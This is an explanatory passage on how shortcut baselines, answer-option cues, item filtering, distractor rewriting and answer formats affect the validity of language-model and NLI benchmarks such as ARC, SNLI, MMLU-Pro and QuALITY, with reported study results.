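Khashabi and colleagues mention another kind of edit, replacing New York with New Zealand in the question about the longest period of daylight. Almost all the words stay the same, but the right answer changes from June to December because New Zealand is in the southern hemisphere. A solver that simply associates long days with June will keep its old answer.

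For *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made 600 edits of this sort by hand, half of them to premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI. Their RoBERTa model scored 91% on SNLI when given both sentences, and another copy trained on the hypotheses alone scored 70%. The full model could therefore have earned most of its score without using the premise.

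To test whether the model relied on the same cues, the researchers chose pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labeled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers.

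A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old label and get almost every edited pair wrong. The full model got about 73% of them right. The edited pairs covered six kinds of label change, with 50 pairs each. The model's accuracy was between 76% and 90% on five kinds, but 42% on changes from neutral to entailment. The word-based classifier, which also used both sentences, scored 16% overall.

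The other 300 edits were to a related dataset, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The full model got about three-quarters of these right, while the word-based classifier got 24.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is. The evidence supports this, though 73% is still well below the model's usual 91%. The old cues probably caused some of its errors, and others may have come from edited sentences that were harder or less like the training data. As the researchers say, using the premise is also only a minimum requirement for reasoning. A model that used the word "camera" in the premise to reject a hypothesis about crying would meet that requirement.

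#### Similar tests on recent models

An easier test is to compare each model's scores with and without the question. In the 2025 study of 12 models, Balepur and colleagues found wide gaps on ARC and MMLU, so the models weren't relying only on the options. The gaps were much smaller on SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. GPT-5 Mini and two other models did about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, having the question helped much more. A model may therefore depend on cues in one setting but not another, so an evaluator should test it in the setting that produced the score.

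*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment, and its results are less reassuring. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the key evidence, so a different diagnosis becomes correct. The table shows how three models responded to the edited cases when they had diagnosed the originals correctly.

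| Model | Originals diagnosed correctly | Kept the old diagnosis | Changed to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |

All three models kept the old diagnosis more often than they changed to the right one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to statistical shortcuts, meaning that the models rely on common symptom patterns instead of the evidence that should change the diagnosis.

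The cases were unusually hard, however. The researchers chose patients for whom the estimated probabilities of two diseases were less than half a percentage point apart, so even the original descriptions were hard to diagnose. The edited ones still contained much of the evidence for the old diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them valid, but agreeing that a diagnosis fits is easier than finding it unaided. Testing physicians who had not seen the answers would show how much of the models' failure was due to the difficulty of the cases.

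The comparison also has no word-matching baseline. Running one on both versions of each case would identify the pairs where word association alone favors the old diagnosis. If the models kept their old answers mainly on those pairs, they would probably be following the same cue. If they kept them equally often on the other pairs, there would have to be another cause, such as giving the new symptoms too little weight.

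## Separating, removing or rewriting the questions the baseline solves

Once the check shows which items the baseline solves, the benchmark's creators can report those items separately, delete them, rewrite them, or change how solvers answer. A benchmark that tests fact-finding may need no change. For a benchmark meant to test reasoning, each of these remedies has a drawback.

| Change | What it achieves | Main cost |
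|---|---|---|
| Report solved and missed items separately | Keeps every item | Readers may assume that the missed items are hard for everyone |
| Delete the solved items | The total no longer depends on items that word matching solves | Fewer items, a larger share of them faulty, and a bias against solvers like the one used as the filter |
| Rewrite the distractors | Keeps the number of items | New flaws, such as a second right answer |
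| Change the answer format | Gives solvers less help from the options | Harder grading or fewer usable questions |

### Reporting two scores

Reporting separate scores for the questions the baseline solves and those it misses is the easiest remedy because it requires only item-level results. However, the label on a subset can suggest more than the split shows. ARC's Challenge set contains the questions that two word-based solvers got wrong, but its name sounds like a general description of difficulty.

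For years, language models also did much worse on the Challenge set than on the Easy set, which seemed to justify the name. Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, the published version of the 2024 study, showed that much of this gap arose because many researchers had scored each option alone. The gap shrank for all eight models tested when they saw all the options together and picked a letter.

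| Model | Easy, options alone | Challenge, options alone | Gap | Easy, options together | Challenge, options together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 67% | 18 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83% | 63% | 20 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77% | 59% | 18 | 98% | 94% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 64% | 20 | 98% | 93% | 5 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 82% | 60% | 22 | 97% | 93% | 5 |
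| Mixtral 8x22B | 86% | 67% | 18 | 97% | 91% | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85% | 66% | 19 | 95% | 85% | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 55% | 25 | 93% | 82% | 11 |

The gaps are in percentage points and come from unrounded scores. They average 20 points when each option is scored alone and about 6 when the options are presented together. Borchmann concludes that the Challenge set had looked hard mainly because of the scoring method.

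That is right about the size of the gap, but the two sets still differ in their error rates. With the options shown together, Llama 3.1 70B's error rate fell from 16% to 2% on the Easy set and from 36% to 7% on the Challenge set. Both sets lost more than three-quarters of their errors, and the Challenge score rose further largely because there were more errors to remove. All eight models still got Challenge items wrong at least twice as often as Easy ones. The Challenge set is therefore harder than the Easy set, but it is no longer much of a challenge, since a 2024 model scores 95% on it. A label such as "missed by word matching in 2018" would be accurate whatever later models score.

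The scoring method also distorted comparisons between models. Meta reported Challenge scores of 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of more than 35 points. Borchmann ran both models both ways. Meta's Llama 2 score matched the result from scoring each option separately, while its Llama 3 score was close to the result from showing all the options together. When both models were scored the same way, the gain was 7 points with the options separate and 12 with them together. Developers rarely stated which method they had used, so Borchmann had to infer it from the scores.

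### Deleting the solved items

The main argument for deleting solved items is that they can hide progress on the rest. Suppose word matching solves 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a new model raises accuracy on the other 400 from 30% to 45%. Overall accuracy rises by only 6 points, and a better search program could produce the same rise without improving on the harder items. About two-thirds of ARC's items are in the Easy set, so a single score for all of ARC would mostly reflect items that simple methods can solve.

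*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) uses AFLite, a method that trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, deletes the items they predict most reliably, and repeats the process. The best score fell by 30 points on the filtered version of SNLI and by 20 on that of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Models trained on the filtered data also did better on separate tests with unfamiliar or deliberately difficult examples, which suggests that training on the deleted items had led models to rely on cues that do not hold elsewhere. This supports filtering training data, but a test set has to meet other requirements, such as ranking models fairly.

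#### Items that are hard for one kind of solver

Using a solver to filter questions puts that solver, and similar ones, at a disadvantage. This happened to text search on the Challenge set and to the language models that Phang and colleagues used as filters.

Strong filters also made the rankings unstable. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After Phang and colleagues filtered the test items with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing scores about 33%. Nearly all the scores were within about ten points of each other, so a few lucky answers could change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models might reduce the bias against any one of them, but would take more computation.

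#### A larger share of faulty items

A solver usually "fails" an item whose answer key is wrong, even if it picks the option that is actually right. A filter therefore tends to keep faulty items along with hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula for the effect:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here *π* is the share of all items that are faulty, *c* is the share of faulty items that survive the filter, *f* is the share of all items that survive, and *θ* is the share of survivors that are faulty.

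Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and text search picks the marked answer on 60% of the sound questions and 20% of the faulty ones. Deleting every question where it picks the marked answer leaves 380 sound questions and 40 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 9.5%.

Since *c* can't exceed 1, the faulty share can't rise by more than a factor of 1/*f*. About a third of ARC's items went into the Challenge set, so faulty items could be at most three times as common there as in the whole collection. Stricter filters can raise the faulty share much more. Guo measured this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs whose labels people had rechecked. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of them. One image classifier got a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had wrong labels. All 66 classifiers in the main test got the same 3.8% of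 the images wrong, and 61% of those had wrong labels.

The closest case to filtering with a retrieval baseline is VQA-CE, which keeps only the questions about images that simple shortcut rules get wrong. Guo counted an answer as disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators had given it. Disputed answers made up 40.2% of VQA-CE, compared with 19% of the collection it came from. A text benchmark may behave differently, but Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where stronger filters left more sentence pairs that annotators disagreed about. Disagreement can mean that an item is hard or ambiguous rather than wrong, but in each case a single answer key is a poor way to score it.

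Human review seems to prevent much of the problem. ImageNet-A started with photographs that a classifier got wrong, and people then selected the clear ones. One annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong, which is no worse than in ImageNet itself. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures written to fool a model, had fewer disputed answers than ordinary questions, perhaps because it excludes questions that annotators judged invalid.

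*DatBench* (2026), which combines tests of models that read images and text, starts its review with the items that every tested model got wrong. Another model then checks these items for wrong answer keys, ambiguity and unreadable images. This process removed 42% of the spatial understanding items, but less than 1% of the items in some other categories. *DatBench* acknowledges that such a strict policy may also remove some valid hard items.

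Faulty items may affect the scores more than the rankings. Guo found that 32% of the images in the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, another filtered benchmark, had no correct answer in the key. Correcting the keys changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The correction gave models credit for some answers previously marked wrong, but it also took away credit for answers that had matched a wrong key.

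#### Cues that survive the filter

Deleting the questions that one solver gets right does not remove the cues that other solvers can use. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) filtered QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, by deleting every question that at least two of three language models answered correctly without the passage. This removed 49.7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B, which was not one of the three models, still scored 33% on the remaining questions without the passage, compared with 25% expected by chance.

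Filtering can make a benchmark easier to exploit. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, made partly to stop models from answering without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from cues in the options alone. The filter had lowered the scores of models that were only prompted with the options, but the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

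Deletion also removes some good items by accident. In the QuALITY filter, three random guessers would have removed 15.6% of the questions. A retrieval baseline also gets some questions right by chance, so it is better to delete only the items whose saved sentence states the answer. A person can then check a sample of the remaining items for faults, and the creators can publish the deleted ones so others can restore them.

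### Rewriting the distractors

Replacing an item's distractors keeps the item in the benchmark, but it doesn't always stop a search from finding the answer. For the barometer item, the corpus contains many sentences that connect "barometer" with "pressure", and changing the other options does not affect how well those sentences match. To compete with "pressure", a distractor would also have to appear often with "barometer". "Weight" might, because some texts describe a barometer as measuring the weight of the air, but a pupil could then reasonably argue that "weight" is also correct.

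The same problem appears in MMLU-Pro, which expanded MMLU's questions from four options to as many as ten, using distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues compared the original and repaired versions of two benchmarks. The table shows the share of items that their language-model judges flagged for each flaw.

| Repair | Flaw | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
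| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Distractors that are also correct | 10% | 22% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | More than one right answer | 18% | 4% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Options of different lengths | 52% | 43% |
| HellaSwag to GoldenSwag | Grammar that doesn't fit the question | 68% | 79% |

One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. Ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, and items like this account for some of the drop. MMLU-Pro also has harder questions and more options, so these results don't show how much is due to faulty distractors.

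The flag rates are estimates. On writing flaws, the best single judge agreed with a human researcher 82% of the time, and a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the individual percentages because the same judges checked both versions.

Model-written distractors can also introduce new giveaways. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer from the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. These scores cover 19% and 34% of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

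Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found the opposite for most of their models, which gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. They prompted the models without training them on the task, and training gives a model more opportunity to learn how GPT-4 Turbo's distractors differ from those written by people. Reasoning models still exploited MMLU-Pro's options more than other models exploited MMLU's, so harder distractors did not solve the problem.

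Asking a language model to correct the flaws did not work well either. Balepur and colleagues asked three strong models to rewrite items from TruthfulQA, giving them a list of each item's writing errors. Before the rewrite, 97% of the items had at least two errors. Afterward, 64% to 68% still did, and 56% to 68% had a new error.

Human correction is more thorough, but it takes a lot of work. When Piercy and colleagues had people recheck LVBench, a long-video benchmark, they corrected 20.5% of the answer keys and changed the content of more than 30% of the items. Errors left in place can spread to other benchmarks, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found for wrong answer keys in MMLU-Pro. After any rewrite, the evaluator should run the retrieval baseline and heuristics again, because a new distractor may be unusually short or share too few words with the stem.

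### Changing the answer format

The other approach keeps the questions and changes what solvers see or how they respond. This can remove cues in the options, but it does not stop a solver from looking up the answer.

#### Free answers matched to a reference

In answer matching, the model is given only the stem and writes its own answer. A second language model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the answer key. The second model does not have to solve the question, so its task is much easier than judging an answer without a key.

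Chandak and colleagues tested this on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A rule-based program could check the free-form answers reliably, so they used it as the standard for comparing five ways of grading one model. They measured agreement using Scott's *π*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with the rule-based check |
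|---|---|
| Free answer matched to the key by a small model, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free answer judged without the key by a much larger model, DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Options scored alone by likelihood | 0.07 |

In most of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. This is a fault only if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can produce answers, which is what most users need. Scoring each option on its own, the method that made the Challenge set look so hard, had the lowest agreement of the five, which is another reason to avoid it.

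On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, models scored more than 20 points lower when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and some changed places in the ranking. Grading the written answers cost no more than grading multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to discuss.

The main drawback is that many questions are lost, because they make sense only with their options or have several right answers without them. Without its options, the mineral item could be answered with "color", but the keyed answer is "luster". Chandak and colleagues removed such questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which cut the number of questions by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could get credit from the matching program by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

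#### Showing the options after the reasoning

A benchmark can keep its options but show them only after the model has reasoned about the stem alone. The model must then pick a letter immediately. Grading stays as simple as in ordinary multiple choice, but the model can't use the options to guide its reasoning.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using several question formats. Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote free answers. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because a program marked the free answers by fixed rules and could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their scores were a good guide to how well they could answer without options.

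The method works less well for reasoning models, which usually can't answer without reasoning again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues therefore also replaced one option with "No other option is correct". In a four-option benchmark, this replaced the right answer in a quarter of the questions. Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points for most models, which suggests they had been using the options in the second step.

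Piercy and colleagues adapted the idea for AI agents that search through videos. The agent sees the answer options only after it finishes searching. Across three agents and six benchmarks, scores averaged about one point lower than in ordinary multiple choice, and the largest drop was 3.4 points. The agents therefore did not need the options to search. They could still use cues in the options when choosing an answer, so the small drop doesn't show that the benchmarks lack such cues.

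#### Pooling the options

Eltahir and colleagues take several questions about the same passage, image or topic and put all their options into one list. The model assigns one option to each question and can use each option only once. Five questions with four options each give a pool of 20. For *N* questions and *M* options, the probability of guessing a whole group correctly is:

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

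The chance of guessing all five answers correctly is about one in 1.9 million when the questions share a pool of 20 options, compared with one in 1,024 when each question has its own four. A model also gains less from rejecting a question's three distractors, because the pool still contains the answers to the other questions. Eltahir and colleagues call the points a model loses in the pooled format its "elimination credit".

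| Model, on QuALITY | Multiple choice | Pooled | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 |

All 18 models lost points on every benchmark they were tested on, and on QuALITY the weaker models usually lost more. The longer prompt probably did not cause the losses. When the researchers filled the pool with answers from unrelated groups, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as in ordinary multiple choice. However, the models answered with little or no written reasoning, so the losses might be smaller if they could reason in writing first.

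Pooling needs no new questions, but it can give a question a second right answer. A check by three language models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions because another option in the pool also seemed correct. Pooling also leaves other shortcuts in place. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, models kept more than half of their accuracy without the passages, whether or not the options were pooled. A retrieval baseline would probably still work after pooling. If the barometer item shared a pool with questions about thermometers and hygrometers, a search could still match each instrument with what it measures.

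### What to report

Whichever change the creators make, other researchers need enough detail to repeat the check and interpret the score. The table lists what to report, with the 2018 text search on ARC as an example.

| What to report | Text search on ARC |
|---|---|
| Corpus and its date, with any cleaning for leaked answers | ARC Corpus, 14 million sentences, released in 2018 |
| Scoring formula and settings | Elasticsearch's score; formula not given |
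| Tie rule | 1/*k* credit for a *k*-way tie that includes the right answer |
| Chance and how it is defined | 25.02%, from random guessing |
| Every heuristic and corpus tried, including those that scored badly | Text search on the web crawl, 50.2%; PMI on the web crawl, 52.8% |
| Score with an interval | 48.6% on all 3,548 test items, with a 95% interval of about 47.0% to 50.2% |
| Item-level results | Not published; only totals are available |
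| Claim the score is meant to support | Word matching on this corpus does far better than guessing on these items |

For each language model in the comparison, the report should also state whether the model received each option alone, all the options together, or the options only after reasoning. If the creators deleted or rewrote items, they should report which solver selected those items, how many there were, and how many faults a person found in a sample of the final set.
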